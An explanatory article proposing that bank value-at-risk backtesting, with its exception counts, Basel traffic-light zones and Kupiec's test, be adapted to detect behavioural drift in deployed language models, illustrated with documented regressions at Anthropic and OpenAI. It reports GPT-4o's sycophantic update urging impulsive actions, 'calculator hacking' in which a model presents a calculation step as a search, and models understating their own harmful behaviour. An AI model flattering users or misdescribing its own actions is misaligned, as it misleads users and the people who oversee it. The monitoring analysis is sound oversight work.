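# Backtesting deployed language models: using bank risk tests to detect behavioural drift

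## What is a backtest, and what would it test in a language model?

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. Banks backtest the models with which they measure market risk, the risk of losing money because prices move. Each day the model produces a figure for the loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, and afterwards the bank records whether it did. Bank supervisors, who have required such records since the late 1990s, respond in steps as the count of bad days rises. (Traders use the same word for running a trading strategy over old price data, which is a different exercise.)

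Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, pose a similar problem. Someone tests a version, finds its behaviour acceptable and deploys it. Months later, the product with the same name may respond differently, and the old test results would no longer describe it. Counting bad test results each day might reveal the change, much as counting bad trading days reveals a faulty risk model. This is a proposal rather than an established method, and some parts of the bank procedure suit language models better than others.

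### Value at risk and the daily record

The forecast in a bank backtest is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, for example on 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, a chapter of the international rulebook for banks, calls it "a measure of the worst expected loss". This is a little misleading, because losses sometimes exceed it.

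Suppose a bank holds €1 million of shares, and its daily gains and losses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of €10,000. It should then lose more than 2.33 standard deviations, or €23,300, on about one trading day in a hundred. That amount is its 99% one-day VaR. VaR does not measure how far a loss exceeds it, so losses of €24,000 and €240,000 both count only as exceeding it.

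Real price moves are not so tidy, and holdings change, so banks use more elaborate methods and compute a new VaR every day. The backtest needs only the result. Write $L_t$ for the loss on day $t$ and $\mathrm{VaR}_t$ for the forecast made beforehand. The record for that day is

$$I_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A day that scores 1 is called an exception. If the VaR is €23,300 on each of three days, and the bank gains €4,000, loses €9,000 and loses €31,000, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of outcomes that stay within the limit, so a sound 99% VaR should have 99% coverage. The Basle Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, set out the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). In its example of 200 trading days, a sound 99% VaR should produce, on average, 198 covered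 outcomes and two exceptions.

A model whose coverage is slightly too low can understate risk by a lot. In the portfolio above, a model that put VaR at €18,800 would still cover 97% of days, although the correct figure is almost a quarter higher. The Basle Committee gave this as its reason for wanting to tell 97% coverage from 99%, even though a year of yes-or-no records separates the two poorly. Under the current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks still backtest a 99% daily VaR over 250 trading days, but they now calculate capital from expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond VaR.

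### What drift is, and what resembles it

Behavioural drift is a change, whatever the cause, in how a deployed system responds compared with its validated baseline. The baseline is the measured behaviour of the validated version, including its normal variation. Suppose an evaluator gives the system the same 500 test prompts every day. A judge (a person, a program or another AI model) marks each response as acceptable or a failure. At validation the system failed on 2% of prompts, so ten failures in a day is normal. The evaluator counts a day with 19 or more failures as an exception.

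Other definitions of drift lead to other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, takes the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which a changed model and a reference model give the acceptable answer. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

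$$D = \frac{\text{requests with a different outcome in the new version}}{\text{all requests put to both versions}}.$$

An outcome here is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, abstaining or passing it to a human. *RADE* treats any nonzero share of changed outcomes as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself, since an update may be an improvement. The same measure can be applied to passes and failures. If ten prompts in the battery begin to fail and ten others stop failing, the failure rate stays at 2%, although 4% of outcomes have changed. The failure count is closer to the bank's count of exceptions, but it misses changes that cancel out.

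Random variation between answers looks like drift when only two runs are compared. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so an unchanged system can answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. If every prompt in the battery had an independent 2% chance of failing, two runs of the same system would disagree on about 4% of prompts, as many as in the reshuffle just described. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero does not eliminate the variation. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load, and that batch size can alter the computation enough to change the output. Kaplan measured the variation by asking each of 40 model configurations every question twice. On one set of questions, the two samples typically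 differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance alone would produce.

A change in what users ask can also raise the failure rate while the system stays the same. For example, an assistant might fail on 1% of coding questions and 6% of medical ones. If medical questions rise from 20% to 40% of the total, and the rest are about coding, its overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. A fixed battery removes this effect by holding the questions constant. Banks do something similar when they compute what the Basel Committee calls hypothetical profit and loss, which revalues yesterday's positions at today's prices and leaves out the day's trading. However, a fixed battery gives no direct evidence about kinds of request it does not contain.

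Drift also excludes behaviour that was bad from the start. If the validated version gave dangerous answers to 2% of prompts, a system that still does so passes every day, because the baseline records what the validators accepted and has no outside standard behind it. The bank test is stricter. Supervisors fix the 99% standard in advance, so a VaR model that was wrong on its first day fails in the same way as one that became wrong later.

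The measured drift also depends on the baseline. In one of Kaplan's experiments, a small open model refused 87% of harmful requests as released, 79% after further training on correct medical advice, and 62% after further training on subtly harmful advice. The last version had drifted 25 points from the released model. To isolate the effect of the harmful content, Kaplan measured from the version trained on correct advice and found a drift of 16 points. For a deployed product, the baseline should be the version that passed validation, with all its settings.

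### What can change behind one name

Those settings matter because a product name covers much more than a trained network. A provider can also change the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, by retraining them or by storing them at lower numerical precision to save money, which is called quantization. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*).

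Around the weights sit parts that a provider can alter in an afternoon:

- the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation;
- the reasoning setting, which governs how much intermediate working the model generates before it answers;
- the serving software and hardware that run the weights, along with the routing that decides which model or machine receives a request;
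- tools, such as web search or document retrieval, and the filters that block some requests or answers.

Changes to these parts alone can alter behaviour a good deal. Leshin and colleagues kept the same model but changed the serving program, and their monitoring system detected the change at its next test. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to a lower default reasoning setting, a fault in how earlier reasoning was handled and a new line in the system prompt.

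Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions about seeking resources and influence for itself. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a control model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the control. A baseline measured with reasoning on therefore can't be used for the same model with reasoning off, so an evaluator needs a separate baseline for each configuration that users can reach.

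Outsiders usually cannot check a deployed model's configuration, so they have to rely on its behaviour as evidence. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the system in service was the one described in the safety documents.

### False alarms, power and base rates

The false alarm rate is the probability that a test flags a system that has not changed. If each day's run of the battery counts as one test and prompts fail independently, a system that still fails on 2% of prompts will produce 19 or more failures on about 0.7% of days, or one day in 150. The limit is 19 because that is the lowest count that an unchanged system reaches on fewer than 1% of days, so it corresponds to a 99% VaR.

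Power is the probability that a test flags a change of a given size. If the true failure rate doubles to 4%, a single day's run has a 62% chance of reaching 19 failures. If it rises only to 3%, the chance is 18%. A power figure therefore means little unless the size of the change is also given. The evaluator can increase power by lowering the limit, but this also increases false alarms. With a limit of 16, the chance of catching the doubling rises to 85%, but false alarms occur on nearly 5% of days. Bank supervisors face the same trade-off. They act on the number of exceptions in a year, which they sort into green, amber and red zones, rather than on any single exception.

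A base rate is how common something is before anyone runs a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. A daily battery of 500 prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic would include such a response about once every six days, so most runs would contain none. Drift also has a base rate. If few systems have drifted, false alarms can outnumber true ones even though each unchanged system seldom triggers one.

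### The missing forecast

With these terms in place, the two procedures line up as follows.

| Bank | Language model |
|---|---|
| VaR forecast, computed anew each day | Baseline limit, set at validation: at most 18 failures in 500 |
| Trading day | One run of the fixed battery |
| The day's loss | The run's failure rate |
| Supervisor, who can raise the bank's capital requirement or disallow its model | Whoever can restrict the deployment: the provider, a business customer or a regulator |

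The comparison between VaR and a baseline limit is the weakest of these. The bank's own model produces VaR, which is a probability forecast, but a language model produces answers without any estimate of how often they will be bad.

An evaluator could ask the model to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did so with twelve model configurations and nine tests of behaviour, including giving in to a user's pushback and lying under pressure. The models' predictions of their own rates had almost no correlation with their measured rates (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Kaplan raises a further objection to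 using self-predictions to detect drift, which is that the parameters that may have changed are the ones that generate the self-description.

So the evaluator has to build the forecast. The simplest forecast assumes that the failure rate will stay where it was at validation, and the limit of 19 is based on that assumption alone. To forecast a new model's failure rates, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took past conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies of each kind. After release, they counted bad replies in live traffic the same way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, which is small enough for the forecasts to be useful. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour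 would stay at its rate in the previous model. They did better in eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between their simulation and the live service. An evaluator who had set a limit from that forecast would have seen many exceptions from the first day, even without any drift.

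A bank's backtest tests the model that makes the forecast, so too many exceptions count against that model. When a language model is tested, the evaluator makes the forecast, so a run of exceptions may mean that the system has changed or that the forecast was wrong from the start. To tell the two apart, the evaluator must first test the limit on a system known to be unchanged, by running the battery many times during validation and checking that exceptions occur about as often as expected.

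## How have changes in deployed models been noticed?

In April 2024 users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the weights were stored in a file that never changed, and that every server ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Anthropic has since described six changes that made Claude's answers worse. None of them altered the weights, and most were noticed through users' complaints rather than the company's own tests.

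Complaints are a poor way to detect changes in a model, though. Willison (2025) remarks that reports of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) note that sceptics attribute such reports to people noticing more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. Because companies are often right to dismiss these complaints, they can easily dismiss valid ones too.

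### Changes around an unchanged model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, combines a Claude model with a system prompt, a set of tools and software that manages each session. All three causes of its decline in spring 2026 were in these added parts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The change was not hidden, since Anthropic announced it inside the product, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

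The second change, on 26 March, contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it for the next edit. Engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The error had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

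A fixed set of 500 separate prompts would never have triggered this error, because no session would have resumed after an hour idle.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

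A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 coding tasks and an unchanged system has an independent 70% chance of solving each one. If the evaluator sets the limit so that just under 1% of runs on the unchanged system give false alarms, a single run will detect a fall to 67% only about 18% of the time. Results from the battery in the running example vary less randomly because its normal failure rate is only 2%, but few tests of difficult work have failure rates that low.

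Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. It found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The changes also overlapped, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic credits users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full", but it did not publish the share of traffic affected by any of the three changes.

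None of them affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the models. An outside evaluator who ran a set of tests through the API every day would have recorded steady results throughout the six weeks.

Users who took their own measurements could also be wrong. One analysed session logs and concluded that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the reasoning might still be happening without appearing in the transcripts. He also pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason.

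The previous summer's faults were in the servers that run the models. The first, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first went to servers configured for much longer conversations. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

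These shares understate how many people were affected. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request reached the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too. But on Google's cloud service, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests to Sonnet 4. Someone who sent 500 test prompts a day through that service for those three weeks would probably never have encountered it.

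Even on Anthropic's own service, the test in the running example would have given little warning of the misrouting. Suppose misrouting raised the failure rate on affected requests from 2% to 10% (Anthropic published no such figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise to only 2.06%, and the daily chance of an exception would rise from 0.7% to 0.9%. Even if 16% of requests had been misrouted all day, as in the worst hour, the chance would have been only 29%.

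The second fault was easier to notice. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the answer. Some people who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters mid-reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A simple program can check for unexpected characters, and Anthropic added such a test after reversing the change.

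The third fault was harder to pin down. In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed an old workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. Without it, a step meant to find the most probable words quickly sometimes returned the wrong ones. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that matched the fault. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

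InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the bugs produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic did not start to investigate until late in the month, when the reports became more frequent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load. On 9 September the company's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), still listed only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests as affected, and the 16% figure was published eight days later.

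Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but they did not capture the problems users described. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

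### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's best-known case involved new weights and reached everyone at once. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

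OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread public reports of the sycophancy before OpenAI withdrew the update.

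Detecting the change in GPT-4o took about two days, compared with several weeks for the Claude routing fault. This is not surprising, since the GPT-4o update changed the tone of ordinary conversation for all users, while the routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI overruled them because its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. A model trained to please users could be expected to do well in such a trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding these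 ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. A daily set of tests would also have missed the change, however many times it ran, if it lacked suitable prompts or its judge rated flattery as acceptable.

### Comparing versions from outside

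Outside researchers have found changes by asking a service the same questions on different dates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The versions were available separately and labelled by date, so the researchers knew that the models differed and wanted to find out how much.

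Their most quoted result concerned prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy in saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. However, all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version usually carried out the check it described. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost capability, meaning what a model can do when prompted well.

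Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gave the same answer, whether "prime" or "composite", would score 50% on that set, so the objection fits the June result well but the March result less well. The choice of composites may matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which are easier to recognise as composite.

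This objection matters less to someone monitoring a deployed product because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, a change in behaviour can break software built on a model even if the capability survives. In the test of computer code, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code despite an instruction to give the code only. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. Software that ran the output directly would therefore have failed far more often, even though a programmer copying the code by hand would have seen an improvement. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were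 getting better or worse.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much a model's answers vary by chance, which later studies often don't do. On a set of opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. The change between versions was much larger, which leaves little doubt that the opinions had changed. Kaplan calls the same-version figures the closest published counterpart to his own comparison of an unchanged model with itself.

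A more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), involved a single model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". OpenAI offered it through its API so that developers could evaluate the model behind ChatGPT. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge model counted negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

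Kirgis and colleagues ran these conversations in early October 2025 and compared them with published mid-August results from an existing test, Spiral-Bench, on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, negative behaviours had outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. In October, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by a similar ratio. The model had improved, but anyone relying on the August result would have been badly wrong about its behaviour in October.

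Different teams produced the two sets of results, so a difference in procedure could explain the reversal. The GPT-4o endpoint gave roughly the same results both times, which counts against that explanation. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and Kaplan objects that neither this study nor the one by Chen and colleagues reports the smallest change it could have detected. The comparison places the change within a period of about seven weeks but does not identify its cause.

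Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the October conversations by hand on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. OpenAI had presented the API versions as a way to evaluate what website users receive, but for this behaviour they were a poor substitute for the website. A battery run only through the API could have raised an alarm about a change that website users never encountered, or missed a change that they did encounter.

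### What a detector would have to catch

The cases differ widely in how long they lasted and how much traffic they touched.

| Change | Time in service | Share affected | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days to first fix | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | User complaints |
| Claude: stray characters, 2025 | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | Not published | User complaints |
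| Claude: wrong choice of words, 2025 | About 9 days for Haiku 3.5, longer for Opus 3 | Not published | Mixed: Anthropic's own observation and user reports |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning default, 2026 | 34 days | Users who kept the default | User complaints |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | User complaints |
| Claude Code: limit on length, 2026 | 4 days | Not published | Broader evaluation, prompted by complaints |
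| ChatGPT: sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | About 4 days | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Testers' unease, then users |
| "gpt-5-chat-latest", 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers, afterwards |

This record includes only changes that somebody noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often deployed models drift. It probably omits small or slow changes, and changes that users don't mind.

The longest of the dated changes lasted 34 days, while a bank's backtest counts exceptions over 250 trading days, so a detector for language models has to work with far less data. If the failure rate in the running example rose from 2% to 3% for only four days, the chance of at least one exception in that time would be about 55%. An evaluator who ran the battery once a week might not run it during those four days.

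More prompts would help detect small changes, but to catch the partial changes in the table, an evaluator would have to send prompts through each product and cloud service that customers use, including in long and interrupted sessions. The evaluator would also need to keep the results separate, because an average over products can hide a fault in one of them. Kaplan similarly found that a single score averaged over all his questions would have missed a shift that was large in some kinds of behaviour and absent in others.

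Overlapping changes make recovery hard to recognise. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on 7 April, Claude Code was still losing its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions. Anthropic introduced the limit on length six days after fixing that fault. An evaluator who saw the failure rate stay high after 7 April might have wrongly concluded that the first repair had failed. Evaluators therefore need a dated log of every change to the system to compare with the test results, but nobody outside the provider has one.

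## How does a bank's exception count work?

An accurate 99% VaR model should have two or three exceptions in a typical year. To decide how many are too many, a supervisor needs to calculate how often an accurate model would reach each count by chance and how often a faulty model would stay below it.

The Basle Committee required banks to make a formal count of exceptions every quarter, over the latest 250 trading days. Successive counts therefore share about three quarters of their days, and an exception stays on the record for a year. Under the current Basel Committee rules, a bank counts exceptions separately for its actual profit and loss and for a hypothetical figure that leaves out the day's trading, then uses the higher count. A day is also an exception if the bank cannot compute its VaR or its result.

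### From 250 days to three zones

Suppose that a model is accurate, so that every day has a 1% chance of an exception, and that no day's result affects another's. The chance of a year without exceptions is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, which is 8.1%. A single exception could fall on any of the 250 days, and each of those cases has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.99^{249}$. Together they come to 20.5%. In general, the probability of exactly $x$ exceptions is

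$$P(X = x) = \binom{250}{x}\, 0.01^{x}\, 0.99^{250-x},$$

where the term in tall brackets is the number of ways to choose $x$ days out of 250. This is the binomial distribution. Its mean is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions, and its standard deviation is about 1.6.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 8.11% | Green |
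| 1 | 20.5% | 28.58% | Green |
| 2 | 25.7% | 54.32% | Green |
| 3 | 21.5% | 75.81% | Green |
| 4 | 13.4% | 89.22% | Green |
| 5 | 6.7% | 95.88% | Amber |
| 6 | 2.7% | 98.63% | Amber |
| 7 | 1.0% | 99.60% | Amber |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.89% | Amber |
| 9 | 0.1% | 99.97% | Amber |
| 10 | 0.02% | 99.99% | Red, as for any higher count |

The zone boundaries follow from the third column. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the amber zone begins at the first count where the cumulative probability reaches 95%, and the red zone at the first count where it reaches 99.99%. The same rule works for other sample sizes. Over 500 days, for example, the amber zone starts at nine exceptions and the red zone at 15.

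An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of having more than four exceptions in a year. *Measuring Traded Market Risk* (Cassidy and Gizycki, 1997), a paper from Australia's central bank, puts the chance at 5%, but the cumulative figure of 95.88% includes years with exactly five exceptions, which are already amber. To keep the share of accurate models leaving the green zone below 5%, the Basle Committee would have had to start the amber zone at six. Taking the higher of two tallies raises the chance further. It would be about 20% if the tallies were unrelated, though in practice they share most of the same market moves.

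An evaluator can apply the rule to the battery of 500 prompts, but the zone boundaries are lower. An unchanged system exceeds the limit on only about 0.66% of days, so it should average about 1.7 exceptions in 250 daily runs instead of 2.5. The amber zone begins at four exceptions and the red zone at eight. Using the banks' boundaries of five and ten would make the test less sensitive than intended.

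### Why one threshold was not enough

The Basle Committee repeated the calculation for models whose true coverage was only 98%, 97%, 96% or 95%. It could then work out how often each cut-off would lead it to reject an accurate model or accept a faulty one.

| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | 98% models accepted | 97% models accepted | 96% models accepted | 95% models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
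| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of five exceptions catches most models with 97% coverage, but it also rejects about one accurate model in nine and misses 43.9% of models with 98% coverage, which have twice as many exceptions as they should. A cut-off of ten rejects only about one accurate model in 4,000, but it misses 77.9% of models with 97% coverage. It even misses models with 95% coverage, which have five times as many exceptions as they should, almost one year in five.

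The Basle Committee decided against a single threshold because no cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. With an automatic penalty at five exceptions, supervisors would have punished many banks for bad luck, but by ignoring every count below ten they would have missed most of the faulty models in the table. The amber zone covers the counts that both sound and faulty models could plausibly produce, and the supervisor asks for more information before acting on them.

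The evidence that a model is faulty also gets much stronger as the count rises within the amber zone. A 97% model is only about 1.6 times as likely as an accurate one to have exactly five exceptions (10.9% against 6.7%), but more than 100 times as likely to have exactly nine. This supports a response that grows with the count, although the chance that a particular model is faulty also depends on how common faulty models are.

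The Basle Committee supported backtesting despite these error rates. It preferred a clear but imperfect standard to one based purely on judgement, or to one that gave banks no incentive to improve their models.

### Kupiec's test

For a single verdict, a supervisor can use the proportion-of-failures test. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed it shortly before the Basle Committee published its zones. The test compares two explanations of a record with $x$ exceptions in $T$ days. One is that the true exception rate is the promised rate $p$. The other is that it is the observed rate, $x/T$. The second always fits at least as well, because it is chosen to match the data, so the test measures how much better it fits:

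$$LR = 2 \ln \left[ \frac{(x/T)^{x}\,(1 - x/T)^{T-x}}{p^{x}\,(1-p)^{T-x}} \right].$$

If the observed rate is exactly $p$, the two explanations coincide and the statistic is zero. The further the observed rate lies from $p$ in either direction, the larger the statistic becomes. In a very large sample, an accurate model would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the usual test rejects any model that scores higher. (The figure comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

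Take six exceptions in 250 days, an observed rate of 2.4%. The exceptions contribute 6 × ln(0.024/0.01) = 5.25, and the other 244 days contribute 244 × ln(0.976/0.99) = −3.47. Their sum is 1.78, and doubling it gives 3.56, so the model passes. The same calculation for other counts gives these values:

| Exceptions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 5.03 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 3.56 | 5.50 |
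| Verdict at the 5% level | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The test accepts one to six exceptions and rejects zero or more than six. It is therefore more lenient than the Basel zones when there are five or six exceptions, and stricter when there are none.

Although the test's nominal level is 5%, Lopez (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, found in a simulation of 10,000 samples that it rejects 9.5% of accurate models over 250 days. Under the binomial distribution, 8.1% of accurate models have no exceptions and another 1.4% have seven or more, and the test rejects both groups. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, compared several backtests and warned that the standard large-sample cut-offs can be highly misleading for a 1% VaR in small samples, so they simulated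 the correct ones. For 500 days, Lopez's companion paper, *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (1999), reports only slight differences between the standard and simulated cut-offs. An evaluator with a short record can avoid the large-sample approximation by adding up the binomial probabilities.

### Why zero exceptions can be a bad sign

Kupiec's test is two-sided, so it checks whether the exception rate equals 1%, not just whether it exceeds 1%. A bank could avoid exceptions by reporting a very high VaR every day, but the figure would no longer describe its risk. One of Lopez's simulated models overstated the variance of returns by half, so its true exception rate was about 0.2%. The test rejected this model in 55% of simulated years, almost all of which must have had no exceptions.

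Cassidy and Gizycki counted exceptions over 250 days for five trading portfolios at an Australian bank. They found none for foreign exchange, two for money-market instruments, six for interest-rate swaps, eight for interest-rate options and ten for government securities. The Basel rules put the foreign exchange portfolio in the green zone, but its VaR model fails Kupiec's test. The model did overstate risk. Over the full sample, its average VaR implied a standard deviation of about $417,000 in daily results, while the actual figure was about $153,000. The money-market model overstated the standard deviation almost as much, yet it had two exceptions and passes both tests, so exception counts can also fail to reveal that a model overstates risk.

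Supervisors have less reason to worry about excessive caution, since they are concerned with whether a bank holds enough capital. Lopez notes that too few exceptions may still indicate a modelling error.

(Some accounts leave out the case of zero exceptions. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calls the statistic undefined there because the formula seems to require the logarithm of zero. But a model with a true exception rate of zero would have no exceptions with probability 1, so the top of the fraction equals 1 and the statistic is 5.03.)

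A fall in a language model's failures is also drift. It may be a real improvement, or the judge may have stopped detecting failures. But zero exceptions in 250 daily runs would be weak evidence of either, because an unchanged system in the running example has a 19% chance of that result.

An evaluator who is worried only about deterioration can do better with a one-sided test. A test that rejects a model at six or more exceptions, with no lower limit, flags 4.1% of accurate bank models and misses 23.7% of those with 97% coverage. Kupiec's two-sided test flags 9.5% of the accurate models and misses 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

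### Longer records and less extreme limits

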